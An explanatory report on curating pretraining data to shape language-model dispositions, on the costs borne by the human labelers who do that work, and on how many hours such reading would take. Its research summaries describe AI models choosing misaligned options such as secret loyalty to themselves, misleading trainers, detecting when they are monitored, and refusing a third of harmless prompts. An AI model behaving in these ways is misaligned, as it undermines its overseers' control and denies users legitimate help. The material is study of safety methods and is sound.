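# The human labor and psychological costs of curating pretraining data for safer dispositions

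## How language models are pretrained and who labels the data

Language models learn from text, and the text a developer chooses affects both what a model knows and how it tends to behave. Disposition-oriented curation means removing, rewriting, tagging or adding training text to change a model's dispositions, which are tendencies that hold across situations, such as deceiving, deferring or being cruel. Someone has to decide which documents are bad, and people who do comparable work for social media platforms and AI companies have reported psychological harm and low pay.

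### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. The model learns to predict what comes next in a very large collection of text, called the corpus. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word may be several. A token averages about four characters, a ratio that *Manacá-1B* (2026) uses to estimate the size of the corpus for a small Brazilian-Portuguese model.

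At each position in the text, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of about 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. This procedure doesn't mark passages as true, kind or legal, so the model is trained to predict a paragraph of racial abuse in the same way as a paragraph from an encyclopedia.

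Pretraining corpora can exceed 10 trillion tokens. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports 17 trillion for Arcee's largest model, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports 20.7 trillion. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under European Union law, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest band on the form. At four characters per token, 20 trillion tokens is 80 trillion characters, or roughly 160 million novels of ordinary length.

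Pretraining alone yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or produce a list of further questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, a series of shorter stages that use far less data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of both, because the Allen Institute for AI, which led the project, publishes its data and code along with its models. The team pretrained their larger model on 5.5 trillion tokens. In post-training, they gave it worked examples of good answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. Pretraining and two brief follow-on stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors, and post-training took about nine days.

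Developers have mostly relied on post-training to try to make models behave well. Curating data for safer dispositions shifts some of that effort to pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Pretraining* that pretraining text about AI systems changed how often small models chose harmful options in test scenarios, and that the difference remained after post-training.

### How developers filter a web corpus

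Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, most of which are useless for training. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents. They dropped pages that were too short or too long, made up mostly of symbols, repetitive, or not in English, which left 38.7 billion. Removing duplicates cut the number to 9.7 billion. The computing for the steps before duplicate removal cost about $11,300. Very little of this filtering targeted harmful content. The list of banned words in web addresses removed about 1 percent of the documents.

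The simplest tool for filtering out harmful text is a blocklist, which flags documents for removal or closer checking if they contain listed words or phrases or come from listed web addresses. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model for mobile phones whose developers used a web address blocklist covering adult sites, malware, phishing and fake news. The processing code for C4, an older and widely used web corpus, includes an optional bad-words filter. Blocklists are fast and cheap, but a word list cannot separate a racist rant from a history of racism that quotes the same slur.

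Developers often use a classifier, a program, usually a small trained model, that sorts documents into categories such as harmful and harmless. The JoyAI developers used a dedicated classifier to detect text that their policies prohibit. OpenAI's summary lists keyword rules, model-based classifiers and hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files) among the measures it may use to keep unlawful material out of training data.

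In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) combined a blocklist with a classifier. Their filter targeted knowledge related to biological weapons rather than dispositions, but the method is the same. They used a language model to draw up a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms and checked about 410 million documents against it. About 91.6 percent contained too few of the terms to need further review. The remaining 8.4 percent, around 35 million documents, were flagged, and the strictest version of the filter deleted all of them. In a milder version, the researchers ran a classifier over the flagged documents in a smaller, later batch of training data and kept the ones it cleared. The classifier used less than 1 percent of the computation that went into training the model.

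Instead of deleting documents, a developer can have a language model rewrite them. This produces synthetic data, which is training text written by a model rather than collected from people. DatologyAI, which curated Arcee's corpus, generated about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text this way to improve training data in general. A developer could also rewrite text at that scale to tone down cruelty while keeping the facts.

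### How a classifier learns, and how it errs

To build a classifier, a developer defines the category and gathers sample documents. Data workers called annotators then label each document, for example as "harmful" or "harmless". During training, the classifier gives each sample a score between 0 and 1, and the training program adjusts the classifier's weights to bring the score closer to the label, so the classifier's standard for "harmful" comes from the labels. After enough examples, it can score documents that nobody has labeled. The developer then picks a threshold, the score above which a document counts as harmful, and tests the classifier on labeled documents that were not used in training.

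The labels used to train data classifiers come from people, language models, or both. *Dolma* (2024), an open corpus of three trillion tokens, used a simple classifier trained on the Jigsaw dataset, a collection of Wikipedia comments that human raters had marked for toxicity. The classifier tagged 1.01 percent of the data for removal. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 198,184 documents, some labeled by experts and some by a language model. Ettinger and colleagues used labels from AI models to train the classifier that sorts their web pages by topic. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for a Japanese model that was also trained on another model's annotations.

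A classifier can pass a harmful document as harmless (a false negative) or flag a harmless document as harmful (a false positive), in which case the developer loses that document. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 documents are harmful, and the classifier flags 140 documents, 80 of them harmful. It has missed 20 harmful documents and wrongly flagged 60 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful documents that it finds, is 80 percent. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are harmful, is 80 out of 140, or about 57 percent. On a corpus of 10 billion documents with the same mix, this classifier would leave in 20 million harmful documents and remove 60 million harmless ones.

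Lowering the threshold lets fewer harmful documents through but removes more harmless ones. A larger share of flags are also wrong when harmful documents are rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 documents were harmful, the same classifier would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag about 60 harmless ones, so nearly nine in ten of its flags would be mistakes.

Real filters face the same trade-off between precision and recall. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter, and their blocklist had 98 percent recall but only 44 to 58 percent precision, depending on the test set. The topic classifier of Ettinger and colleagues has higher precision than recall on its "Adult Content" category, at 89 percent and 57.5 percent. They built it to sort pages by subject, and a developer who used it as a safety filter would miss more than four in ten adult pages.

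Counting false negatives requires reliable labels for documents that the classifier let through, so a person, or a model that the developer trusts more than the classifier, has to review a sample of them.

### Three kinds of data work

A data worker is anyone paid to label, review, write or rate data for AI systems or platforms. Three kinds of data work regularly expose people to harmful material.

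Content moderators decide whether users' posts may stay on a platform. Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators*, gave an estimate of 100,000 people working in commercial moderation. Moderators may have to review text, images and video, including depictions of murder, suicide and child abuse. Steiger and colleagues wrote that the work needs people because errors have serious consequences, the judgments are subjective, and the rules keep changing. Machine learning has improved a great deal since then, but those reasons have as much to do with the task as with the software.

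In filter labeling, annotators mark examples so that a classifier can learn from them. Perrigo (2023) reported the best-known case in the TIME magazine article *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. OpenAI wanted a tool that could detect toxic language, and workers in Kenya supplied labeled examples. They worked for Sama, an outsourcing firm that employs data workers and sells their labor to technology companies. According to another TIME article, dozens of them spent months reading and classifying hate speech, violence and descriptions of sexual abuse. OpenAI confirmed that the workers had contributed to the detector, which it later built into ChatGPT, and said the work had also helped it remove toxic data from training datasets. Related jobs are less visible. For example, Ettinger and colleagues used human annotators to work out which types of document expose private information,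 and language models then applied the resulting rules to millions of files.

The third job is rating or attacking a model that has already been pretrained. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection (choosing the better of several answers), safety evaluation and adversarial testing as tasks for its crowd workers. Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means trying to make a model misbehave. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) notes that moderators review what other people have posted, whereas red-teamers have to draw the disturbing content out of the model, often by role-playing, and then document how harmful it is. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), which is based on 22 interviews with practitioners, distinguishes red-teaming from other data work by this adversarial purpose.

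Filter labeling is the only one of these jobs that directly affects pretraining, because its labels determine which documents enter the corpus. Moderation affects the corpus indirectly, since web crawlers can't collect posts that moderators have already deleted. Rating and red-teaming happen after pretraining.

Workers whose employers call their jobs moderation or compliance may be producing labels for a filter. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teaming, one practitioner described a large outside team that a company had hired to label harmful content for compliance review. The study also quotes the reason for such labeling: "to provide training data for these so-called automated labeling tools."

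### The argument about what developers and governments owe

The concern about the people who clean pretraining data can be stated as an argument in five steps, the last of which is the conclusion.

1. Curating pretraining data for dispositions needs people to read harmful text.
2. Reading that text injures some of them.
3. These workers are poorly paid and poorly protected.
4. Automation does not remove these costs.
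5. Developers and governments therefore owe these workers something.

Premise 1 could mean that some people read harmful text in current practice or, more strongly, that every workable method requires people to do so. A duty toward today's workers depends only on the weaker reading, but a case against this kind of curation itself would need something closer to the stronger one.

Premises 2 and 3 are independent. A well-paid reader with good health insurance could still develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which is marked by intrusive memories, avoidance and heightened arousal after trauma, and a badly paid reader could have no symptoms. Raising wages would address premise 3 but not premise 2. How many people "some" refers to also matters, because an injury rate of one in a hundred would require different measures from a rate of one in three.

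Premise 4 addresses the objection that a program could do the reading. Whether that objection succeeds depends on where the program's labels come from and who checks its mistakes.

Premise 5 is a moral claim, and it does not follow from the factual premises alone. It needs a further principle, for instance that those who benefit from dangerous work should bear some responsibility for its harms, or that a worker's consent to a low wage does not guarantee that the deal is fair. The premise also does not specify who owes what. The outsourcing firm, the developer that bought the labels or the government of the workers' country could owe them higher pay, medical treatment, a cap on hours of exposure, or an end to some of the work.

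## What it means to curate data for dispositions

Curation is disposition-oriented when the developer wants to change how the model tends to behave. Deleting ten thousand forum posts counts if the developer thinks that training on them would make the model crueler to the people it talks to, but not if the developer only thinks the posts are repetitive and badly written.

These purposes differ in what the developer would measure afterwards. Someone improving quality would look at general benchmarks of reasoning or math. Someone removing dangerous knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues did with knowledge of biological weapons, would check whether the model can still answer expert questions, however willing it is to try. Someone removing toxic text would count the insults in the model's output. A developer curating for dispositions would put the model in situations that the training text never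 described and record what it does.

Toxicity overlaps with dispositions, since a habit of insulting people is a disposition. But a toxicity filter would not catch a politely worded short story in which an AI lies to its engineers to avoid being switched off.

The definition also does not specify which dispositions are worth having. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an attempt to give models compassion for animals by adding documents to their training. A developer could use the same method to make a model more obedient to a government.

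### Hard cases

To predict the sentences of a novel narrated by a murderer who enjoys killing and describes it well, a model has to learn something about how such a person thinks. Whether this affects the finished assistant depends on where the assistant's character comes from. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) starts from the hypothesis that pretraining teaches a model to imitate a huge number of speakers, and that post-training then assembles the assistant from fragments of them. On that view, the narrator matters only if post-training draws on him.

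The closest evidence comes from an experiment that added fiction to the training data instead of removing it. Tice and colleagues added 5,219 public-domain stories with kindly AI characters written into them, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion. The stories improved the model much less than short documents about AI systems making high-stakes choices, possibly because most of a story's words go to plot and scenery. If good characters in fiction have so little effect, bad ones may not have much either, though the experiment tested only AI characters. Deleting the murderer's novel would certainly lose that text, and the case that it would improve a model's dispositions looks weak.

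A polite, accurate research paper on deceptive AI would pass a toxicity filter, even though it may explain in detail how a model could mislead its trainers. The blocklist that Tice and colleagues wrote would remove it, because the list flags any document that names certain AI companies or AI safety organizations. But the topic alone can't be the problem, since the documents that the same researchers added to improve their models also show an AI weighing a harmful option before rejecting it. There may be a separate reason to remove some of these papers. Tice and colleagues suggest that detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help the model work out when someone is watching. This concern is about what the model knows, and it would hold even if the papers had no effect on the model's character.

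A racist pamphlet in a digital archive is toxic, but historians need it. An archivist's note about who printed it and why changes what readers learn from it, though a crawler may collect the pamphlet without the note. One option is to have a language model rewrite the pamphlet. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that began as the caption of a postcard showing the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. A model turned the caption into a conversation in which a child asks a parent about the picture. The new version condemns the killings, which the caption did not. But the opening printed in the paper omits the city, the year, the number of victims and that such postcards were popular souvenirs, so the rewrite added a moral lesson to a historical record while removing facts from it. The paper's rewriting instructions also require every sentence to be safe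 when read alone, a rule that a story narrated by a murderer could not satisfy. Keeping the pamphlet and attaching a tag or a comment would preserve the source.

Nobody could settle these cases from a single paragraph, which is a problem for any classifier or annotator that sees documents only in short pieces.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice and colleagues ran a controlled test of a worry about the paper on deceptive AI and similar texts. The internet contains many portrayals of AI behaving badly, from films about robots to technical essays on how AI could go wrong. A model that learns from this text, and is then told that it is an AI, might behave like the AIs the text describes. The researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against what the people responsible for the AI intend.

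The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens in midtraining, a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses longer and better documents. Each model cost about $35,000 to train. The training corpora differed only in what they contained about AI.

For the filtered model, the researchers wrote a blocklist by hand. Some terms, such as "Skynet" or the name of an AI company, flagged a document immediately. Others, such as "robot", counted only if a word such as "deceives" also appeared. The researchers checked the list against 529 documents they had labeled themselves, 230 of which showed AI or other intelligent non-humans in conflict with people. The list had to catch all 230 while flagging less than a tenth of the corpus. It flagged 9.30 percent of the pretraining data and 7.88 percent of the midtraining data,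 including a news report about a university discussion of military ethics. The researchers replaced the text they removed with repeated text from the rest of the corpus.

For the models with added text, language models generated 14.9 million synthetic documents, about 11 billion tokens in all. The documents included news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film summaries. Roughly half showed an AI taking a harmful action, and the rest showed it declining to do so and explained why. One model received the harmful examples and another the good ones. Each set was added to an unfiltered corpus and made up about 1 percent of the training tokens.

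The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the model must design its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The researchers wrote their synthetic documents around 2,671 of the questions and held back the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, to see whether any effect would carry over. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last column shows the models after identical post-training, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

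| Pretraining text | Before post-training, matched questions | Before post-training, held-back questions | After post-training, matched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, with harmful AI examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, with good AI examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Filtered, with good AI examples added | 4% | 4% | 7% |

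Removing 9 percent of the corpus cut misaligned choices by 14 points, and adding 1 percent of good examples cut them by 36. Doing both worked slightly better than only adding examples. After post-training, the benefit of filtering shrank to about 6 points, while the model with good examples kept most of its lead. The additions also lowered the average score across seven general-ability benchmarks from 49 to 45 percent.

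Oddly, the model trained on extra stories about harmful AI was worse than the unfiltered model at first but better after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear representation of bad behavior may be easier to correct. The result could also be chance, since they trained each kind of model only once.

The timing of the good examples made little difference. When the researchers added them only in a final stage of 1 billion tokens, the model made misaligned choices 15 percent of the time after post-training, compared with 13 percent when the examples appeared throughout (both figures are from tests without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless). But the good examples gave no protection against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad material, such as harmful medical advice, becomes harmful in general. All the models showed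 it after that training.

The study's biggest weakness is its test. A two-choice question shows which answer the model thinks an AI would give, and here the right answer was easy to spot. GPT-5.2, a far more capable model, picked the misaligned option less than 1 percent of the time, and 99 percent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The researchers took this as evidence that the questions were valid, but it also means that a model could do well by knowing what a good AI is supposed to say.

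*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can endorse a principle it usually doesn't follow. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by an egalitarian charter or by the lowest price. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it (gave it brief further training) on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, 2 percent, replaced by ones that favored the lowest price, and the rate fell to 13 percent. In conversation, both versions described and endorsed the charter about equally.

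### Rewriting, refusals and tags

Maini and colleagues filtered, rewrote, tagged and added text to train SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They first scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) with both a small classifier, trained on another model's labels, and a general language model. When the two disagreed, they took the higher score because they preferred false alarms to misses.

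A language model rewrote documents scored 1 to 3 as lectures, podcasts and similar formats that explain why the content is sensitive. The worst documents, scored 4 or 5, became source material for dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely refuses and gives a reason. The researchers also had a model turn those dialogues into short essays on ethics. The rewritten web text alone came to more than 100 billion tokens.

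The tags were markers inserted at random at about 5 percent of positions in unsafe passages. To help the finished model avoid unsafe text as it writes, a procedure called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker.

The headline result is a fall in attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complies with, from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. Both figures come from models fine-tuned on school math problems, a kind of harmless extra training that tends to wear away safety training. Before that fine-tuning, every version complied with less than 2 percent of the requests, including the one pretrained on raw data. The lower figure also relies on SafeBeam, which changes how the model generates text and itself depends on the tags. Without SafeBeam the rate was 23.0 percent, so the data accounted for about half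 of the drop.

Training only on documents with a score of 0 worsened the rate from 38.8 to 43.8 percent. Adding the rewritten documents lowered it to 33.6 percent, then the refusal dialogues lowered it to 25.1 percent and the ethics essays to 23.0 percent.

Other researchers have since tested SafeLM and reported worse results. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, fine-tuned it on harmful examples, after which it complied with more than 75 percent of harmful requests, or more than 60 percent with SafeBeam switched on. Minder and colleagues found that it refused 33.2 percent of harmless prompts, although Maini and colleagues had seen no increase in needless refusals on their own test. Minder and colleagues also audited the classifier that came with SafeLM. Of 975 documents it had marked as most harmful, a stronger model judged 61 percent to be benign, including website registration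 records and chemical safety sheets. The audit used a different corpus, but it suggests that much of the "unsafe" text in the original pipeline was harmless.

### Comments inside the text

In 2026 two groups tried leaving the harmful text in place and adding commentary throughout. In Safety Reflection Pretraining, Li, Tang and colleagues cut each document into pieces of up to about 100 words, and a small safety classifier added a verdict after each piece, either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category such as violence. After each unsafe piece they also inserted an end-of-text signal so that the model would learn to stop there. Post-training used the same format, so the finished assistant checks its own answers as it writes them.

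Their main models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. Their model recognized 91 percent of unsafe responses, compared with 80 percent for a model that was trained on the verdicts only in post-training, but it raised slightly more false alarms. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, it complied with 7 percent of harmful requests if the developer controlled the fine-tuning, mixed in a few safety examples and prompted the model to begin with a verdict. Without the safety examples and the prompt, as when anyone can download and modify the model, the rate was 79.5 percent. Stopping when a passage turns unsafe is useful, but it is a narrower disposition than honesty or kindness.

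Minder and colleagues tried to shape the model's character more broadly. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles for that character, and had a language model write short first-person reflections on documents based on those principles. They added the reflections to about 10 percent of the corpus. By token count, half of that text was harmful and half was a random sample of harmless documents, included so that the model wouldn't learn to apply its values only to harmful text. The reflections averaged 53 tokens each and together made up 0.55 percent of the training mix.

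In one study, a 3-billion-parameter model saw reflections from the beginning of pretraining, while another saw the same reflections only at the end. On moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, the early version chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often. The gap was about 4 points in smaller models trained on a fifth of the data. Early reflections also worked better than only filtering out the harmful documents. For resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), late reflections worked at least as well as early ones.

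This seems to conflict with the results of Tice and colleagues, who got most of their benefit from late additions. The two groups used different documents and different tests, and Tice and colleagues also trained their models on multiple-choice questions during midtraining, so the disagreement may be due to what each test measures. On the dilemmas, the early advantage appeared only when the post-training examples were written in the same voice as the reflections.

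### Removing bad text or adding good text

Removing cruel and deceitful text from a corpus should produce a less cruel and deceitful model, because a model learns to imitate its corpus. The drop from 45 to 31 percent in Tice and colleagues' filtered model supports this.

The main counterargument is that a model needs to know about bad behavior to avoid it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with one-billion-parameter models in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, until these made up as much as 25 percent of the corpus. Without steering, a technique that adjusts a model's internal signals as it writes, the model with 10 percent 4chan text was more toxic than the clean one, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on a 100-point scale. With mild steering, the 4chan model was less toxic,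 scoring 16.3 against 36.3.

Their explanation is that a network has more concepts to represent than separate directions to put them in, so rare concepts share space with unrelated ones. If toxicity is rare in the corpus, pushing the model away from it disturbs other concepts too. More examples give toxicity a cleaner direction of its own, which is easier to detect and suppress. Above 10 percent, however, the steered models became more toxic again. Ordinary fine-tuning also gained far less from the 4chan text than steering did, with scores of 37.6 and 39.3. The models were small and the target was toxic language, so the result may not extend to a disposition such as deceit.

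Li, Tang and colleagues argue instead that a model can infer harmful answers from harmless text. They built a fictional world of drugs and their effects. The model could tell a user what a drug does but had to refuse to name a drug that would cause a particular injury. The researchers deleted all text that ran in the forbidden direction, from injury to drug. The trained model still gave the forbidden answer in 30.6 percent of cases when an attacker wrote the first words of its reply, since a permitted statement such as "this drug causes heart failure" contains the same information. Deleting every mention of harmful effects stopped the attacks almost entirely, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 percent. When the researchers added safety verdicts instead of deleting text, the attacks succeeded 7.6 percent of the time and accuracy was 75.0 percent.

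There is good evidence for removing text from pretraining to limit what a model knows. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that removing medical text made it easier to train models to refuse medical questions. They explain that a model that has never seen medical vocabulary can refuse whatever looks unfamiliar, but that this doesn't work for toxicity, because toxic passages consist mostly of words the model has also seen in harmless text. Dispositions are more like toxicity. Deception, for example, has no vocabulary of its own, so removing every word a liar might use would remove all of the text.

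Later training can undo the effects of adding documents. Baines and colleagues also found that models did not reliably generalize from the documents they were trained on. When fine-tuning demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules, training on documents about all seven raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 percent in one model and from 26 to 37 percent in another. The paper also describes conflicting results from other research. OpenAI researchers found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during later training in reasoning, while Anthropic researchers found that documents about their model's principles improved its behavior in new situations and that the effect could survive reinforcement learning.

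Current evidence suggests that adding good text improves a model's dispositions more than removing bad text does, and a developer can do both. But nearly all of this research used models far smaller than commercial ones, and neither method has proved reliable under pressure.

### What each approach asks people to read

A developer who relies on removing bad text must first find it. People have to decide where the category ends, which for dispositions means judging cases like the pamphlet and the novel, and someone has to read what the filter missed. How unpleasant this is depends on the disposition. The 529 documents that Tice and colleagues labeled were largely science fiction and essays on AI safety, while a team trying to filter out cruelty would have to read cruel material.

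Rewriting, tagging and commenting start from the same search for harmful text. Maini and colleagues read examples across the whole range of severity to write their rewriting instructions. But these methods tolerate false alarms better than deletion does, because a needless comment on a chemical safety sheet does little damage and the sheet stays in the data. For this reason, Minder and colleagues deliberately set a low threshold for their classifier and accepted that it was often wrong. The human work was mostly checking the comments, and six co-authors completed 120 reviews of 83 of them. Documents the classifier misses still get no comment, and the audit did not measure how many it missed.

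Adding documents without removing any doesn't require anyone to search for harmful text, which stayed in the corpus in the 9 percent result. The people checking the new documents would be reading about AI systems that behave well, which is mild compared with what content moderators see. This counts against the strong version of the claim that curating for dispositions requires people to read harmful text, at least for dispositions such as deceiving or seeking power. It is less clear whether added documents could also reduce cruelty, because Tice and colleagues tested how an AI treats its overseers.

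A developer who chooses addition may still want to remove illegal material and the most extreme abuse. A developer who keeps some bad text on purpose, as the 4chan experiment suggests, also has to do a smaller version of the search to learn roughly how much of it there is.

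## How much reading the work would take

People could read the whole corpus, read only the documents that a program flags, or label a small sample and leave the rest to a classifier. Reading everything would take more than ten thousand times as many hours as labeling the sample.

### Four assumptions

A token is about 0.75 of an English word, since a token averages about four characters and an English word, including the space after it, five or six.

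People read about 250 words a minute. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found averages of 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction.

A full-time worker reading 40 hours a week for 50 weeks would read for 2,000 hours a year. This doesn't allow for breaks, training or meetings, so the work would take more people than this figure implies.

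An average document has 1,000 tokens, or 750 words, and takes three minutes to read. O'Brien and colleagues used 500 billion tokens for the main stage of pretraining, from about 410 million documents of roughly 1,200 tokens each.

On these assumptions, a billion tokens is a million documents and takes 50,000 hours, or 25 worker-years.

### Reading everything or reading a sample

Tice and colleagues trained each of their models on 550 billion tokens. That is 412.5 billion words, which would take 27.5 million hours to read. The figures for the smaller jobs use the same conversion.

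| Job | Amount of text | Hours | Worker-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole corpus | 550 billion tokens | 27.5 million | 13,750 |
| Read what the blocklist flagged in the main stage | 46.5 billion tokens | 2.3 million | 1,160 |
| Label examples to train a classifier | 10,000 documents, three readers each | 1,500 | 0.75 |
| Audit the filter's decisions | 3,000 documents, one reader each | 150 | 0.075 |

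If the 100,000 commercial moderators estimated by Steiger and colleagues did nothing else, they could read the whole corpus in about seven weeks. People could therefore read a research corpus from end to end, but that would be an absurd amount of labor for a small model.

Reading only the flagged text cuts the work by a factor of about 12. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist flagged a similar share of a corpus of the same size, and those documents would also take about 2.3 million hours to read if they were of average length. One list targeted talk about AI and the other dangerous biology, so the similar totals probably reflect how broadly the researchers drew their lists more than how much bad text the web contains.

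The 1,500 hours of labeling come from 30,000 readings at three minutes each, with three people reading each document so that a majority can settle disputes. Some developers use far less human labor. For *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), two experts at Microsoft labeled 491 web pages, which would take about 49 hours in total at three minutes a page. The team used those labels to refine the instructions for an OpenAI model, which then labeled 3 million pages that would have taken people 150,000 hours to read once at the same pace.

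### What an audit can show

The developer also needs to know what the filter missed. Suppose a reviewer reads 3,000 documents drawn at random from the corpus, checks the filter's decision on each, and finds no misses, or false negatives.

If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of finding no misses in *n* random documents is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest miss rate at which a clean sample would still occur one time in twenty. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A reviewer who reads 3,000 random documents and finds no misses can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1 percent.

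Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug safety specialists use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that seeing no side effect doesn't mean a drug has none.

A corpus of 500 billion tokens contains about 500 million documents, and 0.1 percent of that is 500,000. The clean sample is therefore consistent with anywhere from zero to nearly half a million misses. Lowering the limit takes proportionally more reading. To show that fewer than 500 harmful documents remain, reviewers would have to read 3 million documents without finding a miss, which would take 150,000 hours.

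A clean audit is even weaker evidence if the target is rare. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, sampled from a single day. The study estimated that 0.29 percent of tweets were hateful and 0.025 percent were violent hate speech. If a category of web documents were as rare as violent hate speech was on Twitter, 3,000 random documents would contain fewer than one on average. An audit of that size would find none about 47 percent of the time, even if the developer had never run the filter.

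The rule also assumes a random sample and a reader who recognizes every harmful document. Tice and colleagues designed their blocklist to catch all 230 of their labeled examples, most of which they found by searching for science fiction terms and looking in collections of writing on AI safety. Catching all 230 harmful documents in a fresh random sample would put the miss rate below about 1.3 percent, but their result sets no such limit for the rest of the corpus.

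### What multiplies the small figure

The 1,500 hours buy labels for one category in one language, under a definition that never changes.

Each further language may need its own readers. *AfriHate* (2025) covers hate speech in 15 African languages, and labeling 10,000 full-length documents in each would take 22,500 hours in total. AI tools don't yet remove this need. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) used an AI agent to look for faults in Slovak web text but still needed a native speaker to read pages that included adult spam.

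Rare categories take more reading because a classifier needs plenty of harmful examples to learn from. If hateful documents were as rare as hateful tweets, 10,000 random documents would contain about 29 of them. Finding 5,000 would mean reading 1.7 million documents, which would take about 86,000 hours. Ranking the documents with an existing classifier first can shorten the search. About half of the hateful tweets that Tonneau and colleagues found were in the top 3.2 percent of the classifiers' rankings. Roughly one in 22 tweets in that slice was hateful, and at that rate the search would take 5,500 hours. But the old classifier already recognizes these examples, so a new classifier would learn little from them about what the old one missed.

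Readers also disagree about what to remove. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 web sentences. The sample was weighted toward sentences on which automated systems disagreed. The students gave the same answer 85 percent of the time, but because they wanted to keep most of the sentences, they would have agreed about 72 percent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46.

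Developers can respond by adding readers. *ModelCitizens* (2025) collected six labels for each post, three from members of the group the post was about and three from outsiders. Using six readers instead of three raises the 1,500 hours to 3,000.

Curators can also train the readers and rewrite the definitions. The readers for *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), a dataset of toxic text, had three rounds of training, and their agreement on toxicity was still only 0.56 on a similar scale. They then relabeled some of the disputed examples. The two experts who worked with Mendu and colleagues reached 0.77, and the team revised its guidelines where the two had disagreed. A new definition can make old labels obsolete, and relabeling everything doubles the hours.

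Judging a text takes longer than reading it. For *Talking to oneself in CMC* (2024), a study of Wikipedia discussion pages, two students each spent around three hours judging 100 posts, or nearly two minutes a post. The researchers called the task simple. If a post has 100 words, reading it takes 24 seconds and the rest of the time is spent deciding. Brysbaert also found that people with English as a second language read it more slowly, which matters if an outsourcing firm hires them to label English text.

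With 15 languages, six readers per document, six minutes per reading and one complete relabeling, the work would grow from 1,500 hours to 180,000, or 90 worker-years. That is still less than a tenth of the work needed to read the flagged text in the small research corpus.

Commercial corpora are far larger. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a pretraining corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens. Reading it would take 1.6 billion hours, or 800,000 worker-years. If a blocklist flagged 9.3 percent of it, reading the flagged text would take 74,400 worker-years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that language datasets have been growing 3.7-fold a year.

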